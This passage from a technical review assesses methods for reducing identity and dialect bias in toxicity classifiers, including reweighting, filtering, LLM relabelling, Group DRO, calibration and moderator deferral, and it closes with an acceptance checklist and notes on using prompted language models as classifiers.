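| Civil Comments | weighted | 0.922 | 0.09 | 2.54 |

Weighting did at least as well as adding texts, without requiring any new data, although the changes in false negatives on Civil Comments could be due to chance. The small loss of AUC is expected, because the word "gay" helps predict toxicity on a site where people often attack gay people, and weighting deliberately gives up that information.

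The proof behind the formula assumes that the harmless texts about a group are a representative sample of the harmless things people might write about it. If a dataset has only five such texts, weighting makes them count more in training, but it adds no new contexts, and the classifier can memorise the five. Weighting is therefore the option that takes the least work for a large dataset with a fair number of harmless examples, but it works poorly when there are almost none.

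### Replacing sensitive words with general ones

Deleting group names removes evidence that a classifier needs. In *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019) try the milder step of replacing sensitive words with more general ones. They find sensitive words by using a hand-written list, by looking for words that are common in hateful texts, or by giving the classifier a single word as the whole text. In the single-word test, "muslims" counts as sensitive if it gets a hate score of 0.81, for example.

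They then tried several replacements:

- a part-of-speech tag, such as "NOUN" for "Muhammad"
- a named-entity tag, such as "PERSON"
- a broader term from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning
- a word chosen at random from those with the most similar embeddings
- a placeholder whose embedding is the average of the word and its nearest neighbours with the same part of speech.

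The averaged embedding did best on the Wikipedia templates. It reduced the sum of differences in pinned AUC, the older measure of Dixon and colleagues, from 2.79 to 0.63. Adding harmless texts reduced it to 1.70 and part-of-speech tags to 1.05, but random neighbours increased it to 3.48.

These scores make the method look better than it is, because giving many group names nearly the same representation makes their results similar, whether or not those results are correct. The score for "He is a gay" dropped from 0.79 to 0.49, barely below a threshold of 0.5, and a harmless sentence about a female African Sikh still scored 0.54. Garg and colleagues had the same problem with their placeholder.

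WordNet also produced some strange replacements. At the first level, "Muslim" became "person" and "Sikh" became "disciple", but "straight" became "homosexual" and "queer" became a slur. Anyone who uses this method should read the whole replacement table first. The method makes most sense for names of people, places and organisations, where the specific name rarely matters.

### Filtering out easy examples

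Unlike these methods, filtering doesn't need a list of words or groups. It removes training texts that even a crude classifier gets right, on the assumption that they probably contain a spurious cue.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two filters in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on parts of the data and discards the texts that most of them label correctly. DataMaps tracks a classifier's confidence in each text's correct label during training and classes the text as easy if confidence stays high, hard if it stays low, and ambiguous if it fluctuates. With each filter, the team kept a third of the data and preserved the original proportion of toxic texts.

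For comparison, they included a method that changes the training instead of the data. It combines a large classifier with a small one that sees only the suspected cues, such as counts of swear words:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big)$$

Here $p$ and $b$ are the label probabilities from the large and small classifiers, and $g(x)$ is a learned weight for the small one. Suppose a toxic tweet contains a swear word, and the small classifier gives the tweet a 0.9 probability of being toxic while the large one gives it 0.5. With $g = 1$, the combined probability is 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 instead of the 0.69 it would be with the large classifier alone. Learning the swear word would then reduce the loss very little, so the large classifier has to learn from other features. After training, the team discards the small classifier.

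Zhou and colleagues used 86,000 tweets from a collection by Founta and colleagues, 32,000 of them toxic, and RoBERTa as the large classifier. They measured false positive rates on tweets with three kinds of trigger word: neutral identity mentions, such as "gay" and "Muslim"; possibly offensive identity mentions, including slurs, some of them reclaimed by groups; and swearing that refers to no group. All figures are percentages.

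| Training | Accuracy | False positives, neutral identity | False positives, offensive identity | False positives, swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 10.2 | 85.7 | 64.7 |
| Combined, small classifier sees swearing | 89.7 | 14.0 | 85.7 | 43.7 |
| Combined, small classifier sees all triggers | 90.4 | 11.2 | 71.4 | 44.6 |
| Random third | 94.1 | 9.3 | 83.3 | 67.2 |
| AFLite | 93.9 | 11.3 | 85.7 | 68.0 |
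| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3 | 7.4 | 85.7 | 64.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5 | 6.3 | 85.7 | 62.0 |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0 | 5.9 | 83.3 | 60.3 |

The combined method reduced false positives for swearing by about 20 points, but accuracy fell by four or five points. Targeting swearing also raised false positives for neutral identity mentions to 14.0%, perhaps because the classifier started relying on a different cue. When the team put the small classifier back for testing, accuracy returned to about 94%, so the trigger words had been useful for classification.

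The 85.7% figure is less informative than it looks, because the reported rates fit a group of just 14 harmless tweets, of which the ordinary classifier flagged 12. If the group was that small, the drop to 71.4% amounts to two fewer flagged tweets.

Training on hard examples gave the best balance for neutral identity mentions, with fewer false positives and slightly higher accuracy from a third of the data. The reason is unclear. Neutral identity mentions have almost no correlation with toxicity in the hard examples and a stronger correlation in the easy examples than in the full dataset, yet training on easy examples reduced false positives even further. A weaker correlation in the training data therefore does not guarantee a less biased classifier.

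Wrong labels may explain part of this. Zhou and colleagues read some of the test tweets and found many annotation errors. In one tweet, the writer complains of being so annoying that "I even piss myself off", and the annotators may have judged it by a single word. A filter cannot distinguish examples that are hard because the text is subtle from those that are hard because the label is wrong.

Filtering also fails on some datasets. A second Twitter collection, gathered by searching for hateful terms, was 83% toxic, and its easy examples were 99.7% toxic. Filtering is worth trying on a large, mixed dataset when nobody knows which cues to look for, with a random subset of the same size as a control.

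### When the cue is a dialect

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans, with its own grammar, vocabulary and spellings. Classifiers tend to flag it even in tweets that mention no group. Sap and colleagues (2019, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026) found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets.

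A debiasing list cannot fix this, because the evidence is spread over many ordinary words and constructions, with no group name to swap. The lists that Badjatiya and colleagues extracted from Twitter data hint at the problem, since they include informal words and spellings such as "yo", "yall", "gotta", "feelin" and "tryin", which people would be unlikely to put on a list of identity terms.

Zhou and colleagues used an existing program to estimate each tweet's dialect and measured false positives on AAE tweets. They also ran their classifiers on 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their own race. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so comparing the results for Black and white authors assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

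| Training | F1 | False positives, AAE tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Combined, small classifier sees dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, hard | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| DataMaps, easy | 91.9 | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 1.94 |
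| Relabelled | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Training on hard examples looked promising on AAE tweets, but it increased the ratio between Black and white authors. Only relabelling clearly improved both measures.

### Correcting the labels

Some of the dialect bias comes from annotators. Sap and colleagues found that telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. In their 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Balancing or weighting such data does not correct the wrong labels.

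Zhou and colleagues tested whether correcting labels would help. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, four AAE sentences paired with versions in the English more typical of white Americans, and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier labeled the translation harmless, the team changed the tweet's label to harmless. They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that annotators had called toxic, about 12%.

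The resulting classifier had the lowest false positive rate on AAE tweets and the smallest racial disparity of any method in the experiment. F1 fell by 0.7 points, but the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, so a fairer classifier may lose points for correct predictions.

The evidence has weaknesses. Three authors checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84%. If that rate holds for all 954, about 150 of the changes were mistakes. The procedure also changes labels only from toxic to non-toxic, so some drop in flagged AAE tweets was almost certain. Changing the labels of 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets would have been a useful control. It would also have helped to report the share of abusive AAE tweets that the new classifier misses.

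Translation adds its own errors. GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and its translations can make a text more toxic or remove an insult. Zhou and colleagues strongly caution against using synthetic translations in real systems. They recommend human translations, and annotators who speak AAE or are experts in it. Relabelling is the right choice when a sample of supposed false positives shows that the labels are wrong, because no other method here can correct them.

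### Bias linked to the author's group

*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a classifier can pick up any difference in style between groups of authors if the labels are unevenly distributed between them. The training sets had as many positive as negative tweets overall, but one group of authors had four positive tweets for every negative one, and the other had the reverse. In every test, the classifier made more false positives for the first group, whether the groups differed by race, gender or age.

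In the hate speech test, the classifier flagged 80.3% of harmless tweets by white authors but only 1.8% of those by other authors. The researchers' design determined the direction of the bias, so the result shows how the fault arises but not how common it is on real sites.

The team then tried adding tweets to balance the labels within each group, weighting tweets by the formula of Zhang and colleagues, and using a new method called Debiased-TC. Debiased-TC gives each word in a text a weight before classification. Training adjusts these weights to help one classifier predict the label and to keep a second from predicting the author's group. The table shows the gaps in error rates between racial groups, in percentage points, for one of the two kinds of neural network.

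| Method | Sentiment, false positive gap | Sentiment, false negative gap | Hate speech, false positive gap | Hate speech, false negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.6 | 41.5 | 78.6 | 37.2 |
| Weighted | 25.5 | 41.4 | 87.5 | 31.9 |
| Tweets added | 21.0 | 3.9 | 88.8 | 26.2 |
| Debiased-TC | 6.1 | 4.6 | 76.0 | 17.1 |

Debiased-TC worked well for sentiment classification, and accuracy rose slightly. For hate speech detection, it left a false positive gap of 76 points, which is too large for use on a website.

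Liu and colleagues conclude that weighting is ineffective against this kind of bias, because not every tweet by a group's members has the group's style. That conclusion may be premature, because the weights may not have taken effect. With a 4-to-1 imbalance, the formula gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5, which should balance the labels much as adding tweets does. But for the other neural network, the sentiment results with and without weighting are identical to two decimal places.

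All three methods require data on each author's group during training. Few websites have that data, and collecting it raises privacy problems.

### Data written or labelled by language models

Language models have made training data far cheaper since Zhou and colleagues' work. The studies from 2025 and 2026 do not yet change the conclusion about bias, because few measure it and those that do have mixed results. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026), for example, uses a language model to guide the generation of toxic training texts and reports the best average F1 on four benchmarks, but F1 does not show which groups the errors affect. *PromptAug* (2025) also reports better classification from generated examples but leaves social bias to future work.

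Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) measured fairness in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*. They started with 2,649 Dutch posts that mention a social group and used four methods to make copies that mention a different one. In two methods, a language model swapped the group, either choosing the new one freely or taking it from a list of 85 terms. The third method substituted terms from a dictionary, and the fourth tried every term and kept the versions to which GPT-2 assigned at least as high a probability as the original. The team tested the classifiers on very short template sentences. Lower scores are better in every column.

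| Source of the copies | Swap gap, harmless | Swap gap, toxic | Difference in error rates between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood under GPT-2 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Every method nearly eliminated the gap on harmless sentences but made the classifier less consistent on toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies caused this. Another possible reason is that the original classifier caught 91% of offensive posts, compared with about 80% after debiasing. Fewer toxic sentences may therefore have been close enough to the original classifier's threshold for a swap to change the result.

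The language model wrote better Dutch than the other methods, but it made mistakes such as replacing a football club's colours with levels of education. Training on the likelihood method's copies gave the best fairness scores, but that method also supplied more than twice as many copies as either language model method, which may explain part of its lead.

The best evidence on labelling costs comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* by Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026). They trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of about 26,000 for $28. When tested against human labels, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on human labels in three of four cases, with about the same balance of false positives and false negatives.

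When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment was anti-immigrant, it tended to label anything that combined immigration with a negative tone as hostile, which is the same kind of shortcut that trained classifiers take. They then split the task into two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. On comments about welfare and economic competition, this reduced the excess of hostile labels over human judgement from 28.7 points to 0.7. On comments about border control, the excess was large with either wording (45.1 points with one question and 49.0 with two), so a classifier trained on these labels could learn to flag criticism of policy.

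Classifiers trained on the cheaper labels from GPT-5.2 were also more confident when wrong. Of their errors, 11–30% had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A website that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore catch fewer of their mistakes.

Relabelling an existing dataset with a language model could increase false positives. When Becker and colleagues had a model relabel 7,838 machine-written texts, it changed 748 from harmless to hateful and only 270 from hateful to harmless, the direction Zhou and colleagues needed. Some of the human labels it changed may have been wrong, but a developer should read a sample of the changes for each group before training on them.

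*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The reward models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American Language than on the English of white Americans, and were frequently higher for the latter. A language model trained with such scores might repeat the annotators' bias when it labels tweets, so dialect needs particular care.

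*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports that language models generally labelled hate speech more accurately when the prompt gave them the identity of someone from the targeted group, and that detailed descriptions worked better than naming the identity alone. Giving a model such a persona is therefore a reasonable way to find labels worth checking, with speakers of the dialect or members of the group deciding which ones to change.

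## Checking whether the retrained classifier is fairer

A retrained classifier can treat groups more equally in one respect and less equally in another, so a developer needs to run several checks before replacing the old version.

### Compare several measures of fairness

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training of BERT and RoBERTa with six methods meant to make them fairer. Two methods balance the training data, one across groups and the other across groups and labels. A third adds copies of the training examples with the identity terms swapped. The other three change the training process. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, Attanasio and colleagues' attention penalty spreads each word's attention more widely, and causal debias is meant to make predictions independent of the group.

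The table gives BERT's results for race on Civil Comments. The gaps are the differences, in percentage points, between error rates on comments about black people and comments about white people.

| Training | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.38 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Balanced groups | 79.25 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
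| Balanced groups and labels | 78.00 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| Swapped copies | 76.83 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 78.53 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
| Attention penalty | 79.15 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
| Causal debias | 78.80 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 |

Swapped copies had by far the lowest individual unfairness of the seven, but also the largest gaps in both error rates and the lowest accuracy. Both gaps also grew in the other three encoder set-ups that Wang and colleagues tested for race on Civil Comments, so the larger gaps were probably not due to chance in one training run.

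The ordinary classifier may have been using the group's name to make up for other differences between the comments. If toxic comments about one group are more veiled, a classifier that treats the group's name as a sign of toxicity catches more of them. Training on swapped copies removes this signal, so the classifier misses more toxic comments about that group.

Testing the six methods on race, gender and religion gives 18 comparisons with ordinary BERT. Only one, swapped copies for religion, reduced both individual unfairness and all three gaps (in accuracy, false positives and false negatives), and it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. So besides deciding which measure matters most, a developer should set limits in advance on how much worse the others may get.

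### Choose between classifiers by measuring fairness directly

Retraining usually produces several candidate classifiers, for example with different penalty strengths. Wang and colleagues tested whether they could use the average attribution of identity terms to pick the fairest one. They calculated this average on validation data for the ordinary classifier and the six alternatives, ranked all seven by it, and compared the ranking with the classifiers' individual unfairness on test data. They also ranked them by individual unfairness on the validation data.

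Some attribution methods ranked the classifiers well for one kind of bias, but none consistently matched measuring bias directly by swapping names. The direct measurement was also better at identifying the fairest classifier. Since attribution often takes more computation as well, there is little reason to use it for this purpose.

This is consistent with the finding that attribution can pick out biased predictions, because that test compared comments within one classifier, where only the order of the scores matters. Suppose attributions in classifier A range from 0.1 to 0.3, and individual unfairness rises with them from 0 to 10 points. In classifier B, attributions range from 0.4 to 0.6, and unfairness rises with them from 0 to 2 points. Within each classifier, the predictions with the highest attributions are the most biased, but B is fairer than A despite its higher average attribution.

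Wang and colleagues suspect that debiasing changes the attributions, which would make them hard to compare between classifiers. Differences in confidence can also make them hard to compare. A gradient score calculated on a probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. A classifier that has become more confident can therefore seem to rely less on every word.

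Measuring individual unfairness directly is better, but it can't be the only criterion. In the race comparison above, a developer who used it alone would choose the classifier with swapped copies, which has the largest error gaps. The developer still has to measure those gaps on a large labelled test set, since small validation sets estimate them poorly.

### Look at the probabilities above the removal threshold

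A classifier can rank comments more fairly and still remove more harmless ones. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in three ways on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. One was ordinary training. The second gave each comment the weight

$$w = \frac{N}{G \cdot n_g}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training comments, $G$ is the number of groups, and $n_g$ is the size of the comment's group. Each group combines an identity with a label, such as harmless comments about Muslims. With 20 groups, a comment in a group of 1,000 would get a weight of 8, and one in a group of 80,000 a weight of 0.1. Surana capped the weights at 50. Zhang and colleagues' weights preserve the overall share of toxic comments, whereas these weights give toxic and harmless comments about an identity the same total weight,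 unless the cap applies.

The third method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), tries to reduce the loss of whichever group the classifier handles worst. After each batch of comments, it updates the weight $q_g$ of every group:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \cdot e^{\eta L_g}$$

$L_g$ is the group's current loss, and $\eta$ determines how fast the weights change. Groups with high losses gain influence over the training.

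The table gives results for test comments that mention white people, except where it states otherwise.

| Measure | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
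| Error rate minus that of comments naming no group | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |

Both reweighting methods improved BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless comments about a group get higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that don't mention it, for all eight groups tested. But BNSP AUC fell for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments about those groups became harder to tell from harmless comments that don't mention them.

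The percentages above 0.9 are consistent with a sample of about 183 harmless comments, in which the ordinary classifier scored one comment above 0.9 and the reweighted classifier scored 19 above it. A website that automatically removes everything above 0.9 would remove many more harmless comments if it used the reweighted classifier. The average probability for these comments fell from 0.214 to 0.129, because reweighting pushed most of them towards 0 and a few towards 1. Harmless comments about Muslims and gay people followed the same pattern, with the share above 0.9 rising from 0.5% to 5.4% for comments about Muslims and from 0% to 6.4% for comments about gay people.

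One of the harmless comments was "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks." Its score rose from 0.68 to 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with Group DRO. But the two methods don't always fail on the same comments. The score for a remark about "an old white guy" rose from 0.65 to 0.90 with reweighting but fell to 0.14 with Group DRO.

Comparing all three classifiers at a threshold of 0.9 puts the retrained ones at a slight disadvantage. If they also give toxic comments higher scores, the site could raise its threshold and still catch as many of them. Surana does not report how many toxic comments each classifier scores above 0.9, so the best threshold is unknown. But about seven harmless comments about white people scored above 0.99 after reweighting, so a slightly higher threshold would still flag them.

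### Check calibration for each group

If a site treats a score of 0.9 as near certainty, that score should mean the same thing for every group. Surana measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by probability:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{toxic share}_b - \text{average probability}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of comments in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a classifier gives 100 comments a probability of 0.8 and only 60 are toxic, that bin has an error of 0.20.

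The ordinary classifier's ECE was 0.013 over all comments and 0.010 for comments naming no group. For comments naming each of the eight groups, the ECE was 0.029 to 0.134 higher than for comments naming no group, and all eight confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. Surana calls this gap a hidden fairness violation.

Much of the difference could be chance, because ECE is too high on small samples even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Five comments with a true toxicity probability of 0.5 can't be exactly half toxic, and their toxic share will differ from 0.5 by 0.19 on average. Surana used 15 bins, and the test set had only 83 comments about Jewish people. The gaps also follow the size of the groups closely:

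| Group | Test comments | Extra ECE, ordinary | Extra ECE, reweighted | Extra ECE, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 83 | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| Black | 146 | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 |
| White | 276 | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.032 | 0.049 | −0.008 |
| Male | 506 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
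| Female | 566 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

Surana computed the confidence intervals by resampling the same comments, which does not remove this bias. A fairer test would compare each group with random samples of background comments, each the same size as the group. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) also gives reason for doubt. It reports that, in tabular, image and language data, models with good overall calibration tend to be fairly well calibrated for individual groups too.

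The effect of reweighting is harder to explain by chance, because the gap roughly tripled for white and black people on the same test comments. The large weights may have made the classifier fit a few training comments too closely and become overconfident about similar ones.

None of Group DRO's eight gaps in expected calibration error (ECE) differs clearly from zero, so it passes a test based only on the gaps. But its ECE for comments naming no group was 0.118, twelve times that of the ordinary classifier. It had become about equally unreliable whether or not a comment named a group, so a developer should report the error for each group as well as the gaps.

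Surana's results for Group DRO may not apply to other versions of it. To stabilise training, Surana reduced $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.001, which left 83% of the group weight on comments naming no group. Group DRO is meant to concentrate on the groups the classifier handles worst, and this version may have hardly done so.

### Recalibration and separate thresholds

Adjusting the scores takes much less computation than retraining. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities, so a $T$ above 1 makes the classifier less confident. Surana found that the best $T$ was 1 for all three classifiers, so scaling left their probabilities unchanged.

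Using one number for all comments cannot correct overconfidence that affects only some groups. It also can't move every score in the same direction, because it pulls high probabilities down and low ones up. Group DRO had raised the scores of most harmless comments, so adding a constant to the raw scores might have helped more.

Any recalibration needs labelled comments that the classifier has not trained on. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that the calibration guarantee can be meaningless if there are too few of these comments, and that a change in the data may require another correction. Calibration doesn't ensure fairness. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), calibrating scores before a fairness adjustment often improved fairness or accuracy, but not consistently.

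A site can also use a different threshold for each group. Surana searched for thresholds that brought each group's total error rate as close as possible to the rate for comments naming no group. On test data, the gap barely changed for comments naming white people, from 0.199 to 0.197, and grew for comments naming Muslims, from 0.093 to 0.112. According to Surana, most harmless comments scored near 0 and a few scored very high, so no threshold could separate those few from toxic comments with similar scores.

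Total error may also have been a poor target. About a third of the test comments about white people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so more of them are probably hard to classify. If the complaint is that the site removes harmless comments, the developer should try to equalise false positive rates instead.

Other adjustments have worked better. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, used the Fair Score Transformer, which changes a classifier's probabilities as little as possible to meet a fairness limit. They measured equalised odds, the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates between comments that mention a topic and those that don't. For BERT on Jigsaw's comments, the gap for religion fell from 0.18 to 0.08. But the adjustment did not help every group within a topic. The gap fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Muslims but stayed at 0.06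 for Jewish people. It also stayed at 0.15 for LGBT people, although the gap for gender as a whole halved.

*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that for several kinds of fairness constraint, the best rule needs only one parameter per group, even when comments mention more than one group. With ten groups, a site would need ten parameters instead of a separate threshold for each of up to 1,023 combinations. The site still has to detect which groups each comment mentions, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

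### Check what happens when people review uncertain cases

Many sites let the classifier decide the clear cases and send the rest to moderators. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways of choosing comments for review. One sends those with the highest toxicity scores, and the other sends those with probabilities closest to 0.5. If moderators can read a share $\alpha$ of all comments, the combined accuracy is

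$$\text{Accuracy}_{\text{combined}} = \text{Accuracy}_{\text{classifier}} + \alpha \cdot E(\alpha)$$

where $E(\alpha)$ is the share of the reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, moderators read 5% of comments, and 40% of those would have been mistakes, combined accuracy is 92%.

Choosing by uncertainty consistently worked better, even when classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments were tested on comments from news sites. However, Kivlichan and colleagues assume that moderators are always right. They also report accuracy for all comments together, so their results don't show which groups benefit.

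In Surana's test of the ordinary classifier, deferral helped some groups much more than others. The table shows the results as the classifier decides a smaller share of comments. The last three columns give each group's error rate minus the error rate for comments that name no group.

| Share decided by the classifier | Error rate, all | White | Muslim | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 0.199 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
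| 90% | 2.41% | 0.131 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 0.135 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 0.114 | 0.037 | 0.001 |

The overall error rate was only 0.75%, but the error rate for comments about white people was still more than 11 percentage points higher than for comments naming no group. Many of the errors on comments about white people were high-confidence predictions, so the classifier never sent those comments to a moderator.

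Deferring uncertain comments to moderators can even raise a classifier's error rate for a group. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 comments about a group right and 30 wrong, and it is confident about 35 of the correct ones and 20 of the mistakes. If moderators take the other 45 comments, the classifier decides 55 and gets 20 of them wrong. Its error rate rises from 30% on all 100 comments to 36% on the 55 it still decides.

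Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this problem on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifier deferred more cases. On Civil Comments, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On every dataset, the worst group did worse than it would have if the classifier had deferred the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but picked them at random, regardless of group.

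The two experiments had different results with Group DRO. Jones and colleagues found that deferral improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset when the classifiers were trained with Group DRO. The error rate of Surana's Group DRO classifier rose as it deferred more comments. The most likely reason is that Jones and colleagues' classifiers were similarly accurate for all groups before any deferral, while Surana's still had an accuracy gap of 20.5 points for white people. A developer should therefore close the accuracy gap first and test deferral again after every retraining.

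### Repeat the test with other seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce classifiers with nearly the same accuracy but very different fairness. Baldini and colleagues trained 14 language models with several seeds each. One of them, DeBERTa-large, was tested on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. Across seeds, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless texts) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its equalised odds gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

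A developer who compared one ordinary classifier with one retrained classifier could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a method. The variation was smaller on the larger Jigsaw dataset, up to about 0.05. Adding training data on Jigsaw kept reducing the gap after accuracy stopped improving, so a developer should not use accuracy alone to decide how much data to collect.

Seeds also change decisions about individual texts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published one. At least one version disagreed with the others on 34% of test texts. For a second classifier with 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

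These percentages depend on the number of versions, since a text is counted if even one version classifies it differently from the others. The average disagreement between two versions is more useful to a site replacing its classifier. It was 8.3% for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second, so retraining with a new seed alone would change roughly one decision in 12 to 14 on these deliberately difficult texts.

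The versions disagreed more often on texts attacking some groups than others. With the first classifier, at least one version disagreed on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of texts attacking women or men. With the second, the rate for racist texts was more than twice that for texts attacking women or men. Versions also disagreed on texts that all human annotators had labelled the same way, so unclear texts were not the only cause.

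### Small groups and new websites

Surana left out groups with fewer than 50 test comments, including Hindus and atheists, because their results would have been too unstable. That is sensible for a research paper, but a site cannot assume that its classifier treats these groups fairly. Surana also assigned each comment that named several groups only to the first group named, so an error that depends on a combination of groups could go unnoticed.

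A method that works on one dataset may fail on another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, causal debias reduced individual unfairness for gender in all four encoder set-ups on Civil Comments, but in none of them on their second Jigsaw collection. For religion, it did so in one set-up on Civil Comments and in all four on the second collection.

A classifier can also fail almost completely on posts from a new website. When Surana ran the ordinary classifier on HateXplain, its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, barely better than chance. Part of this drop probably comes from the labels. Surana counted only hate speech as positive, so posts that the annotators called merely offensive counted as negative, although a toxicity classifier should flag many of them. It helps to check that both sets of labels mean the same thing before blaming the new website.

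### An acceptance checklist

1. Set limits before retraining for individual unfairness, for each group's two error rates, and for the share of toxic comments that the classifier must catch.
2. Train both the old and the new method with several seeds, and accept an improvement only if it is larger than the variation between seeds.
3. Compare candidates by swapping names in validation comments, then reject any that break the limits on a larger labelled test set.
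4. Choose the removal threshold again after retraining, and read the harmless comments about each group that score above it.
5. Report calibration error for each group beside that of random background samples of the same size.
6. If moderators review uncertain comments, measure each group's error rate on the comments they do not see, and have them read a random sample of confident removals.
7. Repeat the tests on recent comments from the site itself, and mark a group as untested if it has too few comments for a reliable result.

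## When the classifier is a prompted language model

A website can also skip training a classifier and ask a general language model whether each comment is hateful. More sites will have to consider this, because Google is closing Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and its users will get no help moving to another. Jigsaw says the service is closing because AI has advanced and fewer people now need a separate tool for this task.

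A site that prompts a language model doesn't train it, so there is no training run for the automatic misuse detector (MiD) to monitor and no loss to add a penalty to. If a company offers the model only as an online service, the site also can't read or change the weights.

### Steps that need only the model's answers

Per-group error rates and identity-swap tests work unchanged on a prompted model, because they need only the model's answers. A developer can also run the two tests from MiD on a labelled sample, first computing each word's false positive proportion (FPP), then masking the words with the highest values and querying the model again. These tests identify suspect words, but the developer has to act on them through the prompt, the threshold or a second classifier.

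Masking is much more informative if the service returns a probability. If it returns only yes or no, masking a word with a large influence may not change the label, so the influence stays hidden. Asking the model to state its confidence is an unreliable substitute for a returned probability. Wang and Song found that 84% of the mistakes made by one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, came with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more.

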